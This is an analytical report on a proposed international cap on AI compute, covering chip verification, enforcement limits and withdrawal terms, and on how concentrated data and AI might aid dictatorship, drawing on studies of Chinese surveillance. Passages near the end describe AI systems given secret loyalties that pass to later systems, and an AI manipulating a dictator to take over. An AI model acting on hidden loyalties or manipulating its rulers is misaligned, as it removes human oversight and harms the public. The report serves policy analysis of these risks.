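In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put nuclear energy under international control. Its delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, wanted an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and to inspect the rest. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

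A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

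The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Neither government had offered a sequence of steps that a suspicious rival could safely accept. A better sequence might not have saved the negotiations, though, because Stalin might have rejected any plan that kept him from having a bomb.

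An AI treaty would have the same problem. If American companies stopped training before inspectors had searched China for hidden data centres, the United States might lose its lead to a secret project. If China declared its data centres first, it would give American planners a list of targets, and perhaps show which of its chips had evaded export controls, while American companies carried on training.

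States can reduce the risk by taking small steps at the same time. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with joint declarations and shared information. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other about large training runs. They would test their inspection methods before accepting a cap. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. States could also begin with whatever is easiest to check. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could require states to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and smaller ones later.

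However, a gradual approach gives cheats more time to hide chips and developers more time to make models that need fewer of them. The nuclear powers could spend decades building up their inspection system because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed roughly the same.

### How states would leave

A cap on compute is supposed to be temporary, so the members need to know when it will end. Finke looked for guidance in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. Several of the arms treaties let a state leave if it judged that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave a treaty on missile defence in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal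 from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. It is reasonable to postpone this question, the hardest one, because good conditions are difficult to set. A simple condition, such as a year without serious AI incidents, is easy to check but is weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. A panel of experts could judge this better, but governments might not accept it, and companies with billions at stake would try to influence it.

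A state could also leave early, and here the two proposals differ sharply:

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of treaty | Five years, then a decision on what follows | Unlimited |
| Notice before leaving | Four months | Twelve months |
| What happens to the leaver's chips | No special rule | It must hand over or disable its large clusters |
| After it leaves | No special rule | Others may still attack a project to build superintelligence |

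Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. But a member that left with its data centres intact could start a large training run as soon as its notice expired. If the run took 100 days, the others would have a little over seven months' warning before it finished.

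The longer notice and the loss of chips in the MIRI draft would protect the remaining members much better, but they would also make joining riskier. A government that could leave only by giving up most of its AI industry might refuse to sign, or might cheat quietly instead of withdrawing openly. Finke gives a similar reason for preserving more of each state's freedom, though he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

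### What inspectors have and what they lack

Governments already know how to inspect sensitive sites. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could use existing technology to visit a data centre, count the chips and check whether they were switched on. Finding out what a chip has been doing is much harder, especially without seeing trade secrets or military data.

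Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. These are the most important for a treaty:

| Method | What it could do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Confirm which chips a data centre has | Available now | Needs many inspectors, who must know where to look |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large, steady electricity use | Available now | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
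| Cloud companies' records | Show who used how many chips | Available now | Omit chips that developers own themselves |
| Chip registry | Track each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term | Older chips may be missing |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term | A state might build equipment to fool them |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research | No working prototype |
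| Proof of training | Confirm that a training run matched its description | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Secure off-switches | Disable a chip whose permission has expired | Needs research | States may reject foreign control |
| Joint approval built into chips | Prevent training unless several governments agree | Speculative | No prototype |

A *chip registry* works like a national car register. Each chip gets an identity number at the factory, and its owners report every sale and move. Inspectors can visit a site and check its chips against the list. The narrow supply chain helps, as it does with export controls, because only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. But China is building its own supply chain, and a registry would become much less complete if Chinese factories stayed outside it.

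*Location checks* use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

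*Metering* would count operations on the chip itself, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's figure. The H100 already has counters that do this, but its makers designed them to find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. A treaty would need counters that a hostile government couldn't alter without leaving traces. They wouldn't have to be perfectly secure. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but it would struggle to break into thousands unnoticed. A secret flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip would have it.

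For *proof of training*, the developer would save snapshots of the model during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could pick two neighbouring snapshots, repeat the training between them and check whether the first led to the second. This would catch a developer who lied about a declared run, but it would not detect a run that was never declared.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about adding security features to existing chips, which they think could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites.

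### Three tasks and a breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a way to test whether all these methods add up to a working system. They argue that every group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and they divide the work into three tasks:

1. Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, by making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
2. Detect capacity outside the regime, by finding chips that somebody already has and hasn't declared.
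3. Prevent escape from the regime, by making sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules.

They then ask how each task changes when a violation requires fewer chips. The *enforcement breaking point* is the threshold at which a policy stops working. A method that can detect a violation involving 50,000 chips may be useless against one involving 500.

New chips and monitored chips remain fairly manageable in their analysis. Inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory, and governments could cut the power at a monitored site or, as a last resort, stop chip production. Controlling both kinds of chips would take more resources if more people had enough chips to break the rules, but it wouldn't suddenly become impossible.

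Hidden chips are harder to detect at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the detection threshold at roughly 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if somebody were.

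Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million are probably doing ordinary work for owners who have no reason to publicise them, but inspectors would have to check, because a small fraction would be enough for a secret project.

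If the first task succeeds, the search for hidden chips becomes easier with time, because no new chips can be added to the secret stock and the old ones wear out. The members would have to do most of the searching at the start of the treaty, when they would trust each other least.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

The breaking point could quickly become a problem. For example, training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

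That is already well below the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. A larger project would be easier to see: 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. But training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold every year, the numbers would change like this:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
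| 0 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 970 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 107 |

After three years, the secret project would fit in about one shipping container. The larger project would shrink from 29,000 chips to about 9,700 in one year, so it too would fall below the breaking point.

A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would become weaker even if everyone obeyed it, because training methods become more efficient. After three years, a developer could legally train a model as capable as one that takes 27 times the limit today. The members could prevent this by lowering the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters, eventually including some they had little chance of detecting. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, subject to the Council's approval after 30 days.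 This would avoid the delay of amending the treaty, but the smaller clusters would still be hard to detect.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After three years, the secret project would need about 490 chips at the slow end of that range and about 20 at the fast end. Both figures are far below 10,000, so the uncertainty about the rate hardly affects the conclusion about satellites.

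Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. Progress at small scales may therefore be slower than the average, which would help inspectors. But Scher and colleagues note that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and another such jump could come without warning. AI systems that help with research may also speed up progress beyond its historical average.

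Counting training compute also misses other routes to a capable model. Ansari describes how a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, adapt an existing model with typically less than 1% of the original compute, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. A developer can also spread training across many sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In the example, 107 chips could be divided among seven sites, none of them above the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold for declaration. The draft would still forbid this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have very little to find.

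In response, Scher and colleagues' draft would also ban or control research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, while allowing work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but think the cap would fail without them. To enforce them, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them with some ordinary computers might be enough to develop an unfamiliar approach to AI.

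## How is concentrated data supposed to lead to dictatorship?

A treaty on powerful AI would not settle Harari's worry about data, because it could leave out most surveillance technology. He calls concentrated data the recipe for a dictatorship, but he has never set out the whole recipe in one place. His essays and interviews, together with other people's work, suggest four ways it might work:

- Information processing: AI lets a central government use more information than its officials could ever read, so dictatorship stops being less efficient than democracy.
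- Targeting: a ruler who can join up people's records can find and punish a few opponents instead of terrorising everybody.
- Leverage: a ruler who knows the secrets of judges, journalists and military officers can blackmail or manipulate them.
- Replacement: AI does the work of police, clerks and soldiers, so a ruler no longer needs people who might refuse an order.

Better information processing would mainly help existing dictatorships last. Leverage and replacement could also help somebody end a democracy. These mechanisms depend on personal data to very different degrees, and replacement hardly depends on it.

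### Can the centre know enough?

Harari argues in his 2018 *Atlantic* essay that the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one partly because the Soviet system was centralised. Democracies spread information processing and decision-making among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. Machine learning may reverse this disadvantage, because an algorithm usually improves as it gets more examples. He thinks a government that made all its citizens share their DNA and medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research over countries that kept such data private.

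For example, if a disease affects one person in a million, a database of a million people contains about one patient, and a database of a billion contains about 1,000. Researchers can learn a lot more from 1,000 patients than from one.

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a different explanation of why central planning fails. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which only the people on the spot have. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge can't reach a central board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know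 why it is scarce.

Harari argues that Soviet planners had more information than they could process, a problem that faster computers solve. Faster computers don't solve the problem Hayek described, which is that the planners never received the information they needed.

Sensors have solved part of Hayek's knowledge problem. A shipping company can now track every empty container, and a taxi app knows where all its drivers are. But a factory manager may not know how she would respond to a 10% rise in the price of steel until it happens. She may also know that an old machine could run for another year and keep quiet about it because she wants a new one. A ministry could ask her, but she would answer with the ministry's likely reaction in mind.

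Hayek's argument offers little reassurance about dictatorship, however, because it concerns running an economy. A ruler can leave most prices to the market and collect centrally only the information that matters politically, such as who is organising a strike. China has for decades combined a decentralised market economy with central supervision of a few important statistics.

A more damaging objection is that frightened people lie, and polling more of them only makes the ruler much more certain of a false figure. Suppose 40% of a population supports the ruler and 60% doesn't, but three in ten of his opponents are scared enough to say they do. A poll will show 58% support. If the pollsters ask 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If they ask 100 million, it shrinks to about a hundredth of a point, but the result is still 58%.

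*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) extends this objection to AI. Algorithms pick up biases in democracies and autocracies alike, but citizens of a democracy can protest, sue or vote when they notice one. An autocrat who has silenced his critics may see only data that reflects his own assumptions. Officials make the problem worse because their careers depend on the figures they supply. China built an online system for reporting disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but when a doctor in Wuhan warned of a similar illness in late 2019, the local authorities punished him and hid the outbreak from Beijing. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials met their targets by moving people from their village homes into city apartments.

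Centralising data could help a ruler catch such officials. If Beijing had direct access to phone locations and bank payments, it could see whether the people in those apartments had jobs or were falling back into poverty. Concentrating data may therefore reduce distortion by officials but not by frightened citizens.

A ruler must also want to hear the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper published by the University of Chicago, models how a calculating dictator can end up badly informed. Repression makes him safer for now, but it also makes losing power worse for him. He therefore promotes loyal people over competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. An AI adviser might be both loyal and competent, which would weaken this argument, but only if the dictator chose a system that contradicted him.

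A misled dictator may still keep power for a long time. Mao's regime survived the Great Leap Forward, the forced industrialisation campaign that caused a famine and killed tens of millions of people. So the objection by Farrell and colleagues counts strongly against the prediction that AI will make dictatorships better run than democracies, but much less against the fear that AI will make dictatorships harder to remove.

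Harari's argument about efficiency is also missing a step. Even if AI made central control more efficient, a democracy that put all its data in one place would still have elections and courts, and it would become a dictatorship only if somebody used the data against those institutions.

### Finding a few opponents among millions

A ruler who can't tell his opponents from everybody else has to tolerate them or punish whole villages, professions or ethnic groups. Punishing only his opponents takes fewer resources and leaves fewer people with a grievance. It also gives everybody else a reason to obey, since they can expect to be left alone if they do.

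Suppose 100,000 of a country's 100 million adults organise opposition. The police have an indicator, such as a pattern of phone calls, that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everybody else. It flags 99,000 organisers, but also 1% of the other 99.9 million adults, or 999,000 people. Only about 9% of the people flagged are organisers, because organisers are such a small share of the population.

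The police then add bank records and find a pattern of payments that is just as accurate, with errors unrelated to those in the phone records. Of the 99,000 organisers on the list, 98,010 also match the payment pattern. Of the 999,000 others, only 9,990 do. This shrinks the list from about 1.1 million people to 108,000, about 91% of whom are organisers. The police could not have produced that list from either database alone. Joining records about the same person from separate databases is called *record linkage*.

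Real indicators of political activity are unlikely to be 99% accurate. The weaker they are, the more databases the police need:

| Independent indicators a person must match | Organisers' share of the list, 99% accuracy | Organisers missed, 99% accuracy | Organisers' share of the list, 90% accuracy | Organisers missed, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 1,990 | 7.5% | 19,000 |
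| 3 | 99.9% | 2,970 | 42% | 27,100 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 3,940 | 87% | 34,390 |

With four indicators that are each 90% accurate, the list is mostly right, but it omits about a third of the organisers. The police could catch more of them by accepting three matches out of four, but they would also accuse more innocent people.

These figures assume that the errors are unrelated, but often they won't be. A student may phone activists because they are her classmates, and send them money because they share a flat. Suppose that 10% of the people whom the phone records wrongly flag also match the payment pattern, instead of 1%. Then 99,900 innocent people stay on the list, and organisers make up only about half of it. If 30% match, organisers make up about a quarter. If they all match, the bank records add nothing, and organisers still make up about 9%. A ruler therefore gains much more from records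 about different parts of people's lives than from a second database that repeats what he already knows.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to argue that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, a system with 99% accuracy flags about 100 innocent people for each threat it catches. The government can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but then it misses more opponents. The paper is right that no amount of processing power removes this trade-off, but more kinds of records can greatly reduce it. If the police flagged only people whom two independent indicators, each 99% accurate, both identified, they would flag about one innocent person for each threat caught. With three such indicators, they would flag about one for every 97 threats caught.

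A ruler may not mind false accusations much, because the deterrent is the risk that organising adds. If the police use only the phone records, an organiser has a 99% chance of being on their list, while a neighbour who avoids politics has a 1% chance. That is a strong reason to avoid politics, even though 91% of the people on the list are innocent. Imprisoning all 1.1 million people on the list would require cells and guards, and would anger their relatives. If the punishment is easier to impose, such as blocking the sale of train tickets, the ruler can punish everybody on the list.

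An incident in China's Henan province in 2022 shows how little effort this can take. People who had lost access to their savings in a banking scandal wanted to travel to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red, using a phone system meant to control Covid. The officials didn't need to predict who might protest, because they could target a group with an obvious grievance. But Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such arbitrary restrictions taught people that obedience didn't guarantee safety, and that the accumulated anger contributed to the nationwide protests that November.

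The police have an easier task once people have acted openly. Suppose phone records show that 10,000 people attended an illegal meeting, and half of them are organisers. A single indicator with 99% accuracy would then produce a list of organisers that was 99% right. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of a known suspect and far less reliable at finding unknown ones in a whole population. Concentrated data is thus more useful for punishing people who have already protested than for predicting who will protest.

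Opponents can adapt. People in censored countries invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how self-censorship affects AI censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for scoring political sensitivity. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, reports that self-censorship badly weakened the AI, because it left few examples of what people would say in a crisis. Adding more of the same censored data barely helped. Adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped a good deal, so a censor can partly make up for self-censorship at home by using data from freer countries. Yang called the problem a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's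 *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

But people find it easier to change what they write than what they do. An organiser has to meet people, travel and spend money. She can leave her phone at home, but if she does this every Thursday evening, the gap in her records may attract attention. Yang's result is good evidence about censorship but much weaker evidence about a police force that can link travel, payments and phone contacts.

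Harari expects surveillance to reveal feelings that people try to hide. He imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that measure blood pressure and brain activity, so that someone who claps for the leader while feeling angry could be in a prison camp the next day. The bracelet would have the same problem as the phone records, because far more people in the crowd will be angry about a toothache or a quarrel at home than are plotting against the government, and a pulse doesn't reveal why someone is angry.

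Record linkage can work across separate databases, even without names. A country of 100 million adults aged between 18 and 78 has about 22,000 possible birth dates and two recorded sexes, so roughly 2,300 people share each combination. If the country also has 5,000 postal districts of equal size, there is on average less than one person for each combination of birth date, sex and district, and about 63% of people share theirs with nobody else. Anybody who knows those three facts about one of these people can find them in a file without names. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to talk about big data* (2020) cites work by the privacy researcher Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye showing that buyers of "anonymised" records can often identify the people in them.

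### Secrets as leverage

A ruler who wants to control a country's institutions needs to influence only a few hundred people. The files Harari described on CBS might record affairs, mental weaknesses and corrupt dealings, which he had listed earlier in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020). He imagined the files in foreign hands, but a country's own government would have better access to the records.

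An agency interested only in judges would still need data on nearly everybody, because nobody knows which law students will be judges in 20 years. If it starts watching a judge on the day of her appointment, it may find nothing, but if it has kept everybody's messages and medical records, it can search back to when she was 19. This is a stronger reason to worry about stored data than about surveillance in general.

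How much leverage a ruler needs depends on how much support he already has. Suppose a court has nine judges, and each has a 30% chance of having a secret that would make them give in to blackmail. If the ruler has no supporters on the court, he has only about a 10% chance of being able to blackmail the five he needs for a majority. If four judges already support him, he needs just one of the other five, and his chance rises to 83%. So leverage is most dangerous when institutions are nearly balanced, and a large majority of independent judges is some protection against it.

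Blackmail also gets riskier with each victim. If a ruler threatens 50 people and each has a 5% chance of going public, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. In a country with a free press, that could force him from power. Some victims resist. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King tapes of his private life with an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself, and he carried on. This is evidence that blackmail can fail, but also that it was a danger even in a democracy before computers were widespread.

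Harari also worries that a system with enough data about a person could learn their fears and desires and change their mind without threatening them. Farrell and colleagues found no good evidence of this kind of mind control. They pointed out that advertisers struggle to make people buy one nearly identical product instead of another, and that political beliefs are probably harder to change. They also thought that Cambridge Analytica, the company that supposedly used Facebook data to win the 2016 American election for Donald Trump, had used fairly ordinary methods of limited value. Their evidence is weaker now because they were writing before ChatGPT came out, and an AI that can argue with each voter for an hour has more chances to persuade than an advertisement does. Even so, a ruler who wants to move an election by two points needs only modest persuasion, which may not require anybody's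 medical history.

A dictator in power can use secrets to control his own side. Harari told his wealthy audience at Davos that Stalin's state had watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else. Ministers and generals are best placed to remove a dictator, and they can't easily plot if he reads their messages.

### Doing without people who might refuse

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its peak. That was roughly one agent or informer for every 50 Romanians, and a future dictator could replace most of them with cameras, phones and AI. But despite the Securitate's files, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government collapsed in December 1989 after the army joined the protesters.

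Economists would call Ceaușescu's difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which a person who gives orders depends on others who may have different aims. Police officers, for example, may take bribes or warn relatives before a raid, which cameras can't do. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with this problem as one of AI's advantages for autocrats, along with cheaper surveillance.

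Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the most developed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. If AI can do their work, a very small group might manage without them. The report describes three ways this could happen:

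- A head of state puts AI into the armed forces and civil service that obeys him personally, even when he breaks the law.
- Somebody who helps to build the AI gives it a secret loyalty, which it keeps after the government has bought it and may pass on to later systems that it helps to develop.
- A few people control AI that is much better than anybody else's at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons, and use it before others can catch up.

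Some arithmetic shows why refusal is an important check. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each of whom is 90% likely to obey and any of whom can stop it. If they decide independently, the order gets through only 35% of the time. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, it gets through 81% of the time. Real officers watch each other, so the first to refuse may give others courage, and replacing most of them would remove this effect too.

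AI is closer to replacing a ruler's clerks than a ruler's soldiers. It can already read documents, approve payments and sift through intercepted messages, but a ruler in 2026 still needs people to guard buildings and arrest opponents. Replacing people with AI could also restrain a ruler. An AI that reliably followed the law might be a better check than a frightened lieutenant, though the public would need some way to confirm that it did so. Davidson and his colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group has sole access to the best systems.

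Personal data plays a small part in this. It might help a plotter work out which generals to dismiss, but a plotter whose AI will obey any order doesn't need citizens' health records. A country with excellent privacy laws could still lose its democracy this way. Harari's rule against putting all data in one place wouldn't prevent that, but a similar rule about control of government AI might.

Harari has since argued that dictators should fear AI as well. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that democratic revolutions never toppled a Roman emperor, but dozens fell to generals, relatives and other powerful subordinates. A dictator who relies on AI gains a subordinate that may be more capable than he is. To gain power in the United States, an AI that could manipulate the president might still have to overcome Congress, the courts, the states and the press, while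 in a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only one paranoid man. He also warned that an AI at the centre of such a system would sooner or later make terrible mistakes that nobody could correct.

This gives a dictator good reason to hesitate, but it offers his subjects little comfort, because an AI that took over would be another unaccountable ruler. Even if the AI has no aims of its own, an engineer could secretly build a loyalty into the dictator's system, and that engineer would be the sort of subordinate Harari describes. A dictator who replaces his generals with AI therefore avoids the risk that they will rebel, but he may not know whom the AI obeys.

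### Does the most data still bring the most power?

In 2021, according to CBS News, Harari thought that the countries and companies with the most data would control the world. He also said in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* that the future belonged to those who monopolise data. Many people agreed at the time, and the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had already called data the new oil and China the new OPEC.

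Harari's Davos speech gives a better account, defining the ability to "hack" humans as biological knowledge times computing power times data (B × C × D). If any of the three is zero, so is the result. If two countries have equal biological knowledge, the one with the larger product of data and computing power has the greater ability. A country with four units of each gets sixteen, while a country with nine units of data and one of computing power gets only nine, despite having more than twice as much data. The formula is only a sketch, but it contradicts the idea that whoever has the most data wins.

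Events since 2021 have supported the formula. Developers train the most capable models largely on internet text, books, computer code and material generated by other models, and very little of this comes from government files on citizens. China and India each have about 1.4 billion people, roughly four times as many as the United States, so both should be well ahead if the amount of data a population produces decided the matter. Yet American companies lead, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, expect the United States and China, but not India, to control the future of AI. The US government restricts chip sales to China because it thinks compute is scarcer than data.

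Data still matters to these models, but control over public text may bring more influence than control over private records. A study described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* found that small changes to training data could systematically change a model's answer to the same political question. Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in authoritarian countries can affect AI that democracies develop. A government that controls many newspapers and websites could influence foreign chatbots this way without holding any private records on foreigners.

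For surveillance, however, data is the scarce resource, and the compute required is fairly small. Suppose a government wants AI to read 10,000 words a day from each of 100 million people, which is more than most of them write. That is about 1.3 trillion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. A model with 10 billion parameters uses about 20 billion operations per token, so reading everything would take about 2.6 × 10^22 operations (FLOP) a day. One H100 chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. The government would therefore need roughly 750 chips, less than a thirteenth of the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find.

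The government could use an open-weight model instead of training one, so even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow this if the government declared the chips. But Nvidia couldn't sell it access to everybody's messages. For that, the government would need the cooperation of phone and internet companies, a law that compelled them to hand the messages over, or the ability to break in.

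## What does the evidence say about data, surveillance and repression?

The Chinese government can make phone and internet companies hand over people's messages, and its police have been linking their databases for more than twenty years. Much of the statistical research on surveillance and repression is therefore about China. This research can show what surveillance does for an existing dictatorship, but not whether surveillance could turn a democracy into one.

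### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang wanted a system that covered at least 30 million people, nearly the whole population of the province. The researchers measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

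Simply comparing cities would have been misleading, because police buy surveillance where they expect trouble. A city with a lot of AI might have more protests than its neighbours even if the AI was preventing some. Beraja and colleagues therefore needed something that changes the amount of unrest without otherwise affecting police purchases, and chose the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm or poor visibility can change the chance that a protest also happens in a particular city. An algorithm picked the most useful combinations of 18 weather measurements.

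Unrest clearly led police to buy AI. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate based on weather was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs.

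To find out whether the AI worked, Beraja and colleagues checked if weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have led to eight additional protests would lead to about six. AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, probably because police can't watch that much footage without software. AI that hospitals, schools and state banks had bought made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

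The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is less certain than the evidence that unrest makes police buy AI. Within the margin of error, AI alone could reduce unrest by anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The main analysis also left out contracts with the central and provincial governments, so it shows that local police benefit from surveillance but not that a ruler benefits from putting everybody's data in one place.

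The contracts helped the companies too. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other. But Beraja and colleagues warned against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. The contracts they studied date from before language models could read and summarise millions of private messages, so the study may understate what police can do with AI now.

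### Linked records and political prisoners

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies the Golden Shield, a national police project that is closer to what Harari fears because it linked records from many places. In its first phase, local police got a database of residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and households. The database was part of a national network and was used with a list of people the authorities considered a threat. Hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards. If somebody on the list bought a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted police in their home area, who sent officers to stop them.

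Some places finished earlier than others, so Xu could compare how much each group changed over the same period. In areas that had finished the first phase by 2005, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts then grew by 11.6% more than elsewhere. Xu's most cautious estimate of the difference was 3.6%. The cost of the project doesn't explain the difference, because the central government paid most of it.

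The second phase added street cameras, which the government tried out in about 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a list kept by a US congressional commission. The average county had 0.13 recorded cases a year, and the cameras nearly doubled this by adding about 0.1. Across 660 counties, that is roughly 60 more prisoners a year. This is very few for a country of 1.4 billion people, though the list probably omits many cases, and each arrest may frighten others into silence.

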